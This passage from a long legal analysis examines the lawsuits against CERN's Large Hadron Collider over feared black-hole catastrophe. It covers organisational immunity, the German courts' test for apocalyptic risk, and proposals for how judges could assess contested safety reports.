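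The judges have also applied the test carefully since. The applicants in a later climate case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), included an environmental association recognised under Austrian law. Climate Case Chart's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* reports that the judges doubted whether the association met the test, since it had submitted no substantial evidence about its membership or statutes. They did not have to decide, because the application was inadmissible for other reasons.

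A group like LHC-Kritik might therefore argue for the same right to sue, but the court would have to extend a rule it had confined to climate change. The evidence would be a bigger obstacle. The judges in the climate case relied on a scientific consensus that the harm was real, which governments had accepted, while the consensus on the collider was that it posed no danger. The critics could make the most use of the ruling's section on hearings, which suggests that a national court should at least examine a serious claim before dismissing it.

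### Who answers for CERN

CERN's immunity has a sensible purpose, which the Swiss treaty describes as guaranteeing the organisation's freedom to work and its staff's independence. Without it, a judge in any of 20 countries might stop a project that all of them had paid for, and the two host states would have far more power over CERN than the others. The Fougerolle case suggests that immunity also helps by preventing a company that has agreed to arbitration from reopening the dispute in a local court.

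These reasons are weaker when the complaint comes from someone who never signed a contract with CERN and fears for her life. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the Strasbourg court had considered the rights of people who cannot sue an international organisation. Two British programmers who had worked for the European Space Agency in Darmstadt through outside companies wanted a German court to recognise them as the agency's employees. The judges accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the men had reasonable alternatives to suing it, including the agency's own appeals board and claims against the companies that had hired them. They added that states do not escape their duties under the Convention by transferring work to an international organisation.

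By this standard, CERN's immunity is easier to defend against its builders than against Schröter, because the builders had already been to arbitration, while she had at most a procedure that nobody seems to have tried and that might not cover her complaint. But the lack of an alternative does not automatically defeat immunity. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the Strasbourg court upheld the United Nations' immunity against relatives of massacre victims who had no other way to sue it.

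Holding the member states responsible is also difficult. Under the Swiss and French treaties, neither host state bears international responsibility for what CERN does on its territory. Such a clause cannot cancel the duties those states owe people under the Convention, but the applicants would still have needed to connect a particular government to the danger. Eleven days after refusing interim measures in the collider case, the court rejected a complaint about an employment dispute at the air traffic agency Eurocontrol because the states had played no part in the dispute (*Boivin v. 34 Member States of the Council of Europe*). The collider's critics had a better argument, since CERN's member states paid for the machine and voted on its programme.

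An American court might also have heard a case against CERN. Johnson argued in 2009 that CERN had no immunity in the United States and that a court in Illinois would have had jurisdiction over it. The American share of the collider's computing network was to handle a quarter of the full data flow, half of it at Fermilab, near Chicago. Nobody tested this argument, and a plaintiff would have needed a better legal claim than the one that failed in Hawaii.

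The remaining route in Europe was to sue a government and ask it to use its vote at CERN. Schröter's complaint reached Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, which left open whether a state must protect people from an international organisation it belongs to.

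## 2008 to 2012: the German courts set a test for apocalyptic risk

Schröter could not act against CERN through the Zurich court, but she was a German citizen, and Germany had a vote on CERN's council. She asked the administrative court in Cologne to make the German government use that vote. Her request was more modest than those in the other suits. She wanted the government to press for a cap on the collider's energy at a level that older accelerators had already reached and that she accepted as safe.

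Germany had more influence over CERN than the United States did. Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, a paper from the German parliament's research service, put Germany's share of CERN's budget at about 20 per cent. Lübbert assumed that such a large contributor had considerable influence even though it had only one vote. A German physicist, Rolf-Dieter Heuer, was also about to become CERN's director-general.

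### Cologne and Münster in 2008

The Cologne court refused the order on 8 September 2008, two days before CERN sent the first beam around the ring. Schröter appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster. The collider had already broken down when that court ruled against her on 11 November and again on 17 December.

Both courts held that harm to Schröter was not sufficiently probable. They reasoned that the science was extremely complex and that the government had met its duty by investigating and assessing the risk. Its decision not to intervene was within its discretion. Schröter had not identified any relevant scenario that the assessment had ignored from the outset, and the judges could not see one either. The German courts said more about the danger than the Hawaii court had, although they reviewed the government's opinion without forming their own.

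Schröter then took the refusals to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. She relied on Article 2 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects life and physical integrity. She argued that the government had to seek the energy cap until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. If the court had accepted this, the government would have had to show that the collider was safe, instead of Schröter having to show that it was dangerous.

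The court rejected Schröter's complaint on 18 February 2010 and made the decision public on 9 March. AFP's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported the main finding in English, that she had not offered "a coherent account" of how the disaster she feared would happen.

### How the threshold falls as the harm grows

A chamber of three judges issued the decision, which German lawyers cite as BVerfG (2010). Chambers deal with complaints that raise no new constitutional question, and the judges explain in paragraph 7 that two nuclear-power rulings from the 1970s had already settled the law.

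The judges could have rejected the complaint on procedural grounds. A complainant must normally finish her case in the ordinary courts first, and Schröter's main action was still pending in Cologne. In paragraph 8 they excused her from waiting because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before a final judgment, and if her fears were correct, she would lose her rights permanently.

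Paragraphs 10 and 11 set out the state's duty to protect. Constitutional rights mainly restrain the state, but since a 1975 ruling on abortion the German court has also read the right to life as requiring the state to protect people from dangers that others create. A court will find a breach only if the authorities have done nothing, or if their measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. Where reliable scientific knowledge is still lacking, judges need not help an unproven theory prevail. But officials have a heightened responsibility when they enter unexplored scientific territory, and must inform themselves as broadly as possible before they weigh the risk.

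The decision's most important rule is in paragraph 12. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people might suffer severe harm, an early sign that the danger is developing can be enough to require action. The possibility that a scientific project will cause an event of "apocalyptic" proportions, such as the one Schröter feared, must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology.

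The American standing cases worked quite differently, since the judges there measured the risk to each plaintiff and gave no extra weight to the number of people who might die with her. Kent would have wanted the German judges to put a number on "practically excluded", but they did not, and their decision doesn't indicate whether one in a million or one in a trillion would do. They seem to have been concerned with how good the reasons for fearing an event were, because paragraph 13 sorts dangers by how well someone can justify fearing them.

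| What is known about the danger | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| On established scientific premises, there is reasonable doubt about whether harm will occur | Make every effort to detect the danger early, so that it can respond |
| The harm would be catastrophic or apocalyptic, and there is an intelligible way it could happen that scientists discuss or at least cannot fully exclude | Take suitable precautions or, if the state itself takes part in creating the risk, stop |
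| Someone points to a hypothetical chain of causes beyond reasonable doubt of this kind | Nothing further, because this is residual risk |

Residual risk is the uncertainty that remains because human knowledge has limits. The judges wrote that nobody can escape it in a society that depends on science and technology, and that all citizens therefore have to bear it.

The obligation to stop could have mattered a great deal to Germany, which was helping to pay for the collider. It also avoids the problem that defeated Wagner on redressability, because paragraph 13 concerns the state's own conduct. If the claim of danger had been properly supported, the German government would apparently have had to withdraw from the experiments, even if the other 19 members continued.

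In paragraph 14, the court protects research. The constitution guarantees scientific freedom, and large experiments would hardly be possible if the state could support only those with no conceivable surprises. In return, officials must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk. The judges meant this requirement to keep the scientific debate open and make sure that officials followed its findings, but they did not want it applied so strictly that it hindered research.

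### What a complainant must show first

Paragraph 15 turns the decision against Schröter, after earlier paragraphs that seemed to favor her. Before a court asks whether the state's precautions were adequate, the complainant must give a coherent account showing that a danger exists at all. Isolated warnings do not oblige the state to investigate further, let alone to refute them.

In paragraph 16, the court says authorities could not otherwise separate relevant warnings, which they must follow up, from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". In paragraph 23, it rejects Schröter's central argument and says that nobody can substantiate a warning by calling on the state to disprove it.

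The court explains what substantiation involves in the next two paragraphs. Under paragraph 24, a general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. Anyone raising reasonable doubt must at least address others' attempts to refute the claim. In a highly developed theoretical science, the argument must also be sufficiently expert, and its supporting assumptions must not contradict what the field already accepts. Under paragraph 25, the feared chain of causes must be independently testable. A special mechanism invented for one experiment, with no way of checking it elsewhere, is not a coherent account.

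In paragraph 26, the judges refused to relax these demands even when the whole planet is said to be at stake. The size of the harm obliges the state to act once a substantiated warning exists, but it cannot make up for missing substantiation. Otherwise a complainant could always win by describing a large enough disaster.

This two-stage test is sensible. If a disaster ten times worse required only a tenth of the evidence, a claimant could reduce the evidence she needed to almost nothing by imagining a large enough disaster. A court that requires her to describe a mechanism is applying roughly the filter that Ord and colleagues used for their dropped pencil. The difficulty is deciding how strict that filter should be.

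### Why her sources were not enough

Schröter relied on warnings by scientists whom the decision does not name. In paragraph 21, the BVerfG summarised the dispute from the papers before it. Even the minority who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their theoretical models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most of the scientists who had studied the question ruled out those premises and considered the disaster scenarios refuted.

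Parts of her case were too undeveloped for anyone to refute. Paragraph 24 mentions two supporting ideas, an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published in a scientific journal or worked out even in outline. She also relied on a theorem that the judges considered irrelevant to the collider's safety. They probably meant Rössler's claim that black holes cannot evaporate, since by 2008 CERN had a safety argument that held even if black holes did not evaporate.

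A later post by a collider critic on the Lifeboat Foundation's website gives an idea of the superfluidity argument, which disputed the evidence from neutron stars. The critic claimed that the core of such a star is a superfluid, in which things move without friction, and that a small black hole would sink into the core and stop growing there. The star's survival would then not be evidence that the Earth is safe. The critic counted only three relevant papers in print, two of them in conference proceedings. Even if the argument were right, it would not affect the evidence from white dwarfs.

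The judges also found her reasoning circular. She claimed that the experiments could cause a catastrophe, and when she had to explain why they were dangerous, she cited that same possible catastrophe. The judges warned in paragraph 25 that if courts accepted this reasoning, opponents could stop any research project with a warning tailored to it. Lübbert had made a similar point in 2008, writing that physicists can always construct a theory in which a new machine makes a dangerous particle, especially at energies that no experiment has reached.

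He also pointed out that if CERN kept the collider off because of a supposed residual risk, nobody would have a comparable way to test these theories for the foreseeable future. Schröter demanded an empirical refutation, but capping the collider's energy until someone had carried out the test might well have prevented the test.

Plaga's paper would have been harder to dismiss, because he started from a published model and answered his critics, which is close to what paragraph 24 requires. His scenario may still have been wrong, but a judge could not have called it incoherent. The court did not discuss his mechanism in its decision, and its statement that the minority offered only unrefuted possibilities is hard to reconcile with his paper. If a complaint had relied on him alone, the judges would have had to say more about which side they believed and why.

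### The nuclear rulings

Most of the test came from nuclear law. In the 1970s Germany was building a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A nearby farmer challenged its permit. The Münster court, which later heard Schröter's appeals, asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act gave officials enough guidance to license such a reactor.

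The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978. It held that Parliament had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear energy and had done so. The Act required whatever precautions the state of science and technology made necessary. If engineers could not yet build what scientists considered necessary, officials had to refuse the licence. But the judges did not demand absolute safety, because that would mean forbidding almost every use of technology. It was enough if practical reason excluded the possibility of a disaster. The court treated any remaining danger as residual risk, and the 2010 decision adopted this idea and much of the wording.

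In the other ruling, from December 1979, a woman living near the planned Mülheim-Kärlich power station objected to how officials had licensed it. She lost too, but the judges accepted that the duty to protect also applies to licensing procedures, because careful procedures help prevent accidents.

Paragraph 26 distinguishes these two cases from Schröter's. Everyone in the nuclear cases agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, and the argument was about whether engineers could control it. Schröter wanted the state to remove a danger that the government believed did not exist.

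The distinction is sound on the question of substantiation. The farmer at Kalkar did not have to give a coherent account of how plutonium harms people, because nobody doubted that it does. But residual risk also means something different in the two cases. At Kalkar, it was the risk that remained after engineers had taken every necessary precaution against a known hazard. The collider had no engineered safeguards against black holes, so the remaining uncertainty was whether the physicists had understood nature correctly.

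Ord and colleagues had argued that this kind of uncertainty could make up almost all of the risk. The judges acknowledged the uncertainty in paragraph 22, where they repeated a remark from Kalkar that scientific knowledge is never final and represents only "the latest state of unrefuted possible error". Yet they let the authorities rely on the best-tested knowledge of the day and treated the possibility of error as a residual risk that citizens had to bear. A complainant who could show that one safety argument in a thousand is flawed, but could not identify a specific flaw, would fail under paragraph 24.

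The court had drawn the line between real and hypothetical danger more recently, in a 2002 mobile phone mast case that it cites several times. The complainant feared that radiation below the legal limits might damage his health, and the judges saw no duty to take precautions against purely hypothetical dangers. If they were wrong, later health studies could reveal the mistake and officials could lower the limits, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake about an apocalypse. Paragraph 12 allows for this difference by lowering the threshold for grave harms, but paragraph 13 defines a hypothetical danger the same way for both.

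### Must a layperson argue like a physicist?

The judges demanded expert argument, but a layperson could meet that standard with a well-argued paper by a competent scientist. Schröter was not a physicist, and the judges did not expect her to do the physics herself. She had adopted other people's warnings, as complainants usually do, and the judges objected to the quality of those warnings.

The test is still somewhat circular about who decides what counts as competent. Under paragraph 13, the state must act if scientists discuss an intelligible path to catastrophe or cannot fully exclude it. Scientists were discussing black holes at the LHC, as paragraph 4 of the decision describes. The judges did not require the state to act because they treated the step from a black hole to the end of the Earth as one that the majority of scientists had ruled out. But they also wrote, in paragraph 20, that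 courts cannot settle scientific controversies. To find that a warning contradicts accepted background knowledge, a court has to rely on the majority's view of what is accepted, and Schröter was challenging the majority's judgment.

In *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law about the collider dispute, Arvidsson (2023) describes this problem for outside reviewers in general. When only a small community understands the science, a court or regulator is most likely "at the mercy of the same people it is asked to control". If nobody has been able to quantify the risk, he adds, the reviewer may have to reject the complaint as too speculative.

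The requirement of publication has the same weakness, because physicists also decide what physics journals print, as Rössler had discovered. A critic who is right but far outside the consensus might fail for years to get his colleagues to consider his argument, and therefore lose in court as well. The objection is weak in this case, because Plaga had put a detailed paper online without any journal's approval and got a detailed reply within weeks. The ideas that the court singled out had not been worked out even in outline, so even a sympathetic expert could not have checked them.

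The judges never quite explained why the standard for starting an investigation should be so close to the standard for winning. In paragraph 15, the court rejected both a heightened duty to investigate and a duty to refute, though the two are very different burdens. No one can disprove every possible disaster, but two or three physicists can read a critic's paper and write down what is wrong with it in a few weeks, and physicists had already done this for some of the critics' papers. The court could have required this kind of review without requiring that every possible disaster be disproved.

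### Deferring to a government that pays for the machine

Schröter complained that the government had adopted the majority view, which she thought played down the danger, without checking it. In paragraph 18, the judges rejected this complaint because she had not shown that the government's conduct breached constitutional law, but they went on to answer it anyway.

In paragraphs 19 to 22, the judges divided the work between the executive and the courts. The executive investigates and weighs the science because it has the staff and procedures for it. The courts check whether it has done this properly, and do not replace its judgment with their own. The executive must consider every defensible scientific finding, but need not follow every opinion. A court can object only if there are objective doubts, and these do not arise merely because the scientific majority cannot disprove a purely theoretical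 alternative. The judges thought nuclear physics was so constantly disputed that a stricter rule would end experiments altogether.

This explains why judges should not redo the physics, but it does not really explain why they should trust this government, which paid a fifth of CERN's budget and had voted on its programme. Under paragraph 13, a state that participates has a stricter duty, since it must stop and not merely take precautions. Yet in paragraphs 19 to 22, the judges defer to a state with a stake in the project just as they would to a neutral one.

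The precedents do not fill this gap. To support its deference, the BVerfG cited a ruling that, as the court itself noted, concerned the Atomic Energy Act. Under that Act, a power company applies for a licence, and officials separate from the company examine its plans against a legal standard. Nobody had licensed the collider in this way. Lübbert explained that formal environmental reviews under Swiss and French law covered only ordinary nuisances such as waste water, noise and lorry traffic. He thought a formal procedure for the exotic dangers would make little sense because each machine raises different ones. But without a licensing procedure, the court had no independent official to defer to.

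The decision also does not identify any study that the government had carried out itself. The lower courts had found that the government considered the danger excluded according to the state of science. The physics behind that view came largely from CERN's two safety reports, and Ellis and colleagues, who mostly worked in CERN's own theory division, wrote the second. Each court in Schröter's case thus relied on the body before it, and the government relied largely on the organisation that wanted to run the experiment.

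A court that demanded more independent assessors would have had trouble finding them. Lübbert knew of no outside body that had examined the accusations against the collider or had the expertise to do so. CERN had a near-monopoly in its field. It would be hard to find a qualified physicist who had never worked there or published with its scientists, so critics could accuse any panel of bias to some degree. He stressed that such an accusation need not be fair, and he saw no reason to doubt the assessors' honesty. As a partial remedy, he suggested that the technology assessment offices of the German and European parliaments could commission individual experts, examine their conflicts of interest and combine their findings.

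His own paper was a small example of this. Lübbert had a degree in physics, worked for parliament and not for CERN, and went through the four main disaster scenarios in an appendix. He found that the danger was at the very least extremely small. One reader with a few weeks is no substitute for a full review, but the government could have commissioned a larger study of the same kind for a tiny fraction of its annual payment to CERN. Paragraph 14, with its duty to exhaust the sources of knowledge, could have supported an order to commission one.

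### The question the court left open

Because Schröter had not substantiated the danger, the judges did not have to decide whether Germany owes its citizens protection from an international organisation to which it belongs, and paragraph 27 leaves the question open. The rule that a participating state must stop was therefore never applied to Germany's part in CERN, and it is unclear how a later court would treat the government's single vote.

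The Constitutional Court's March 2021 ruling on climate change may help a future complainant a little. The court held, as quoted in juraexamen.info's *BVerfG als Klimaschützer*, that the duty to protect life and health covers environmental harm regardless of who causes it and how. On its face, this would include harm caused by CERN. But even with the science on the complainants' side, the judges found no breach of that duty, because Germany's climate measures were not wholly inadequate. The complainants won instead because the law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030.

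### The main case, 2011 and 2012

The 2010 decision ended only the interim proceedings. Schröter's main action went to a hearing in Cologne, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Rossler-Cook versus Hawking and the CERN Detectors* dates to 27 January 2011. OpEdNews' *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference*, by a group of the collider's critics, describes a three-hour session in which Otto Rössler argued with two scientists who spoke for CERN. If that is accurate, it was the closest any court came to hearing the two sides debate the physics.

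The court rejected her claim because the dangers she described were only theoretical. Her lawyer, Olaf Möhring, replied that CERN's safety reports also rested on "mere theories". His objection was reasonable for the 2003 report, which relied on Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. It was weaker against the 2008 report, which relied on observations of old white dwarfs, although physicists need theory to interpret those observations.

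The critics were nevertheless pleased, because the presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, had mentioned a safety conference. In their headline, they wrote that the court had called for one, but they quote him as saying only that "it should be possible to discuss the various safety aspects" of the two reports at such a conference. This was a suggestion and had no effect on the ruling. Niemeier apparently thought the subject deserved more discussion, even though the plaintiff had no right to demand it.

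Schröter appealed, and on 16 October 2012 the Münster court rejected her claims for the last time. It went further than any other court in the collider litigation. AFP reports that the judges found no evidence of a danger to public safety and noted that, according to CERN's own reports, nobody's life was at risk. They saw no objective reason to doubt those reports, and Schröter had presented no conclusive evidence.

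Pappas's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a machine translation of an official statement from the state's justice ministry. The statement describes a hazard from the collider as "impossible" according to the state of science, in view of the 2003 and 2008 reports. The German word was probably *ausgeschlossen* ("excluded"), the term the Constitutional Court had used when discussing apocalyptic harm. If so, the Münster judges applied the test from paragraph 12 and found that the collider passed it.

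The judges reached this result by accepting the reports, as far as the two press accounts show. Neither account mentions a court-appointed expert, although German administrative judges must establish the facts themselves and may call one. Neither includes any comment from the judges on who had written the reports or on how CERN's argument had changed between 2003 and 2008. A finding that nobody has given a reason to doubt a report is weaker than a finding that the report is right. The judges did have more evidence than their colleagues had in 2008, since the collider had by then run for two and a half years, but that record was weak evidence against slow-growing black holes.

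## 2009 to 2021: proposals for how a judge could decide such a case

In 2009, no lawsuit had yet produced a ruling on the merits, so Johnson worked through the case himself, partly as a puzzle for law students and partly to give real judges a method. He argued that a court should look closely at who had written CERN's safety reports. The Münster judges apparently did not ask this when they accepted the reports in 2012. Johnson's analysis began with whether a plaintiff could bring a claim without a statute like NEPA to rely on.

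### Can a court forbid carelessness in advance?

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and courts usually deal with it after someone has been hurt. The injury is part of the legal wrong, so a driver who is careless all day but hits nobody owes no damages. A judge who forbids negligence in advance has to rule on an injury that may never happen. Judges seldom need to issue such orders, because the police and safety regulators usually step in first. Johnson imagines a neighbour who gets drunk and fires guns in his front yard while children play next door. Their parents would call the police and not need an injunction.

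No regulator had this role for the collider, so Johnson looked for cases in which courts had acted without one, and found only a few. In 1976, for example, a New Jersey court recognised a telephone company employee's right to a workplace free of her colleagues' tobacco smoke. He also writes that a federal court blocked a homeless shelter beside a psychiatric hospital, but according to his footnote the patients lost because they had not proved their case.

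His main precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A mining company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up the roof of its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its line. Equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge thought some slipping was probable but refused an injunction. He reasoned that money could compensate for damaged track, and that a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence.

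The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, reversed his decision. It accepted that the odds were against a disaster, but wrote that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Equity is the body of law that governs injunctions. Johnson concluded that courts clearly have the power to stop conduct that endangers life, and that a judge who refuses to use it may be making a legal error.

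The ruling shows that a court can act to prevent an improbable death, but it is weaker support for a black hole case. The judges cannot have meant "at whatever odds" literally, since running a railway also puts lives at risk. Nobody in the Kentucky case doubted that an undermined mountain can slide and kill people. The experts disagreed only about whether this mountain would slide. The German Constitutional Court later distinguished its nuclear cases from Schröter's for much the same reason. A plaintiff who relied on *Harris Stanley* would still have to persuade the judge that the collider could pose a danger at all.

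### The preliminary injunction after *Winter*

The plaintiff would also need a preliminary injunction to stop the collider before trial. Johnson applied the generous "serious questions" test. He thought the balance of hardship clearly favoured the plaintiff, even though a halt would idle thousands of people and delay discoveries for years.

Deciding whether the critics' questions are serious is harder. Johnson compared a judge's position with his own. After long study, he could follow much of the physics but still could not say which side was right, and a judge would probably have much less time. John Ellis, the CERN theorist who helped write the 2008 safety report, seemed to doubt that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

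By then the Supreme Court had made the test stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (November 2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it might injure marine mammals. The Ninth Circuit had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely. Johnson's discussion of the test, published a year later, relies on older rulings and does not mention *Winter*.

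This is a serious gap in his argument, because under *Winter* a plaintiff who cannot show that the harm is likely should lose, however terrible it would be, and Johnson himself thought the chance of a black hole disaster very slim. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that serious questions about the merits can still be enough when the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor, but that the plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely. Under the German court's rule, by contrast, the required probability falls as the possible harm grows.

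A plaintiff might satisfy *Winter* by defining the harm as premature commitment to a project, which can be likely even when a disaster is not. Johnson quotes a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about the harm that NEPA exists to prevent. Breyer linked that harm to decision-makers' reluctance to tear down a project once they have built it. But the argument works only where a law requires officials to study the danger first, and the Hawaii suit had failed because NEPA did not apply.

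### Screening the experts

A judge who cannot assess the physics will turn to expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to exclude unreliable expert testimony. Judges should consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have had the chance to review it, and how widely the field accepts it. Johnson thought judges could not use any of these criteria to distinguish CERN's experts from its critics.

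On testability, he argued that only the end of the world could confirm Plaga's or Rössler's theory, and that years of safe running would not prove CERN's. He overstated the problem, because the 2008 safety case depends on the age, mass and magnetism of certain white dwarfs, all of which astronomers can check without a collider.

He was more convincing on peer review. *Physical Review D*, a leading journal, had published Giddings and Mangano's paper, while no journal had published Plaga's. But the Supreme Court valued publication because it exposes mistakes, and Plaga's paper had received detailed criticism online.

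General acceptance among particle physicists clearly favoured CERN. Johnson gave it little weight because the plaintiffs claimed that these physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment. He added that if most of the physicists had agreed with the critics, CERN would have stopped building the collider long before anyone sued.

Johnson even wondered whether any particle physicist's testimony would meet the usual standard, since nobody pays for a second copy of a detector to repeat an experiment. This overstates the problem at the LHC, where two separate teams with different detectors both found the Higgs boson. He also saw that excluding all such testimony would not help the plaintiffs, who also need physics to explain the danger.

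*Daubert* also lists a method's known or potential error rate as a factor. Nobody has an error rate for arguments that a new machine will not destroy the Earth. Johnson did not discuss this factor in his section on experts, although it is the part of the test closest to his own proposal.

### Posner's calculation and Johnson's rerun

The third tool, cost-benefit analysis, is familiar to American judges from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if B < PL, where B is its cost, P the probability of an accident and L the loss an accident would cause. Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to the Brookhaven collider in his book *Catastrophe* (2004):

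net benefit = benefits − costs of building and running − PL

Posner valued a human life at $50,000, which gives $300 trillion for six billion people. He doubled this to allow for future generations, and discounting, which lowers the value of future losses, reduced the total to $500 trillion. He put the risk at one in ten million per year, or one in a million over ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. He had "plucked" the benefits, $250 million a year, "out of the air", and thought even this far too generous. The result was a net loss of $100 million, and Posner suggested that the experiment might not be worth running.

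Johnson then changed two of the guesses, raising the benefits to $350 million a year and lowering the value of a life to $35,000. With these changes, the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. The table shows both calculations and three variations on them.

| Calculation | Benefits | Costs | Risk over ten years | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 1 million | $500 trillion | −$100 million |
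| Johnson's rerun | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 1 million | $180 trillion | +$1.1 billion |
| Rerun, with future generations counted | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 1 million | $350 trillion | +$950 million |
| Posner's figures with the main supernova bound | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 50 million | $500 trillion | +$390 million |
| Posner's figures with the lunar bound at RHIC energies | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $500 trillion | −$4.6 billion |

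The third row corrects an apparent slip. Johnson says he scaled up the $35,000 as Posner had scaled up the $50,000, but he reaches $180 trillion only by leaving out the doubling for future generations. His point still holds after the correction, because the collider still shows a large net benefit. About three quarters of the change between the first two rows comes from the higher guess about benefits, so Posner's verdict on the collider depended heavily on the benefits he assumed would come from basic physics.

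Johnson did not vary the probability, though doing so can make a much bigger difference. The last two rows use upper limits that physicists had published for the risk at Brookhaven. These limits are not forecasts, but a judge who used them in Posner's formula could justify either decision.

The value of a life is just as uncertain. The extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs implies a value of about $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people ask for disproportionately little to accept a tiny risk. Johnson replied that death is equally bad for the victim whether it was likely or not. At $5 million a life, killing everyone would be a loss of $30 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million risk of it would cost $30 billion. Including every future year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, at $129,000 a year, raises the loss to $3.87 × 10²⁴.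 Johnson also noted that American tort law generally awards nothing for death itself, only for the victim's suffering beforehand and the losses of surviving relatives, so damages for instantly killing everyone would be zero.

Some people would call the loss infinite, since nothing humans value would be left. Any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, then makes PL (the probability times the loss) infinite, and no benefit can justify the experiment. If the probability is exactly zero, Johnson takes PL to be zero. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either zero or almost zero. PL is therefore either zero or infinite, depending on how a judge reads that phrase.

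Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If there is any chance he was right, stopping the collider has an infinite expected loss, just as running it does, and a judge cannot use the formula to choose between them.

Numbers are more useful when engineers have experience with the hazard. Johnson's *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021) cites a 1997 case in which a federal court in Hawaii refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. The court relied on estimated costs and probabilities. Rockets had failed before, and scientists knew how plutonium causes cancer, but nobody had comparable knowledge of black holes made in a collider.

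### The review of the assessors

Johnson proposed that, instead of using these tools, courts review the people who assessed the risk. Judges cannot check the physics, but they are experienced at judging whether a witness is careful, honest and independent. His model was the official investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing. The investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam. Johnson thought a court could look for similar weaknesses in an organisation before an accident.

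In 2009 Johnson listed four factors: weak theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and a lack of independence. He added fraud in 2021. A judge might find that any one of these factors, or several combined, justifies an injunction. Johnson applied them all to CERN.

To judge the strength of the theory, a court would consider how new it is and how quickly it is changing. CERN's safety case had changed twice in nine years. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject", while CERN's Scientific Policy Committee described the basis of the safety case as "firmly established theory". Johnson thought a judge could reasonably doubt the committee's description. But a judge who distrusts new theories should also doubt the danger, because only the theories of 2001 gave any reason to expect black holes at the LHC. By 2008, the safety argument also no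 longer depended on Hawking being right that black holes evaporate.

Faulty work includes wrong data, bad calculations and mistaken assumptions. A judge would consider how many assumptions the argument makes, how complicated it is and where the data come from, rather than search for the mistakes herself. Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of the eight white dwarfs in the 2008 safety case. Johnson also mentions that a magnet unit for the collider burst during a test in 2007 because of a design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed.

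Johnson's own work shows how easily a wrong number can spread. In 2009 he wrote that the Brookhaven reviewers had called a one-in-5,000 risk "comfortable". In 2021 he gave the figure as one in 10,000, after he and Kent had discussed it and Kent had corrected it. None of this shows a mistake in the safety case for the LHC, and the evidence from three white dwarfs would remain even if the 2007 paper were worthless.

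"Credulity and neglect" covers honest mistakes with causes such as groupthink, noticing only favourable evidence, and fear of harming one's career. A court could look for these in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Johnson had only public material, and some of it is weak evidence. At a talk at CERN in 2008, Ellis asked anyone who thought black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took the joke as a warning to dissenters, but many judges probably would not.

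Johnson had better evidence in 2021. CERN's chief scientific officer had told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that there was no scientific reason for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument answered every new fear, but a judge deciding how much to rely on a review would want to know that one of its authors had considered the result foregone.

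CERN's weakest point was independence. Giddings was not a CERN employee when he worked on the black hole paper, but CERN had already approved a visiting position for him. Johnson compared the arrangement to a drug company that declared a product safe on the word of five employees, who had relied on a study by one of the five and a sixth person about to join the company. He wrote that this would be an enormous scandal in the drug industry.

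Like Lübbert, he doubted that CERN could find qualified outsiders with no ties to it. This is also a problem for his own test. If no competent physicist counts as independent, CERN fails on independence however carefully it chooses its reviewers, and a judge can't use that factor to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

On the question of fraud, Johnson relied on a book by the journalist Gary Taubes, who alleged that a CERN physicist had presented invented data at a seminar in the 1960s. An allegation that old would give a court almost no information about the collider, and Johnson stressed that there was no sign of dishonesty in the safety work.

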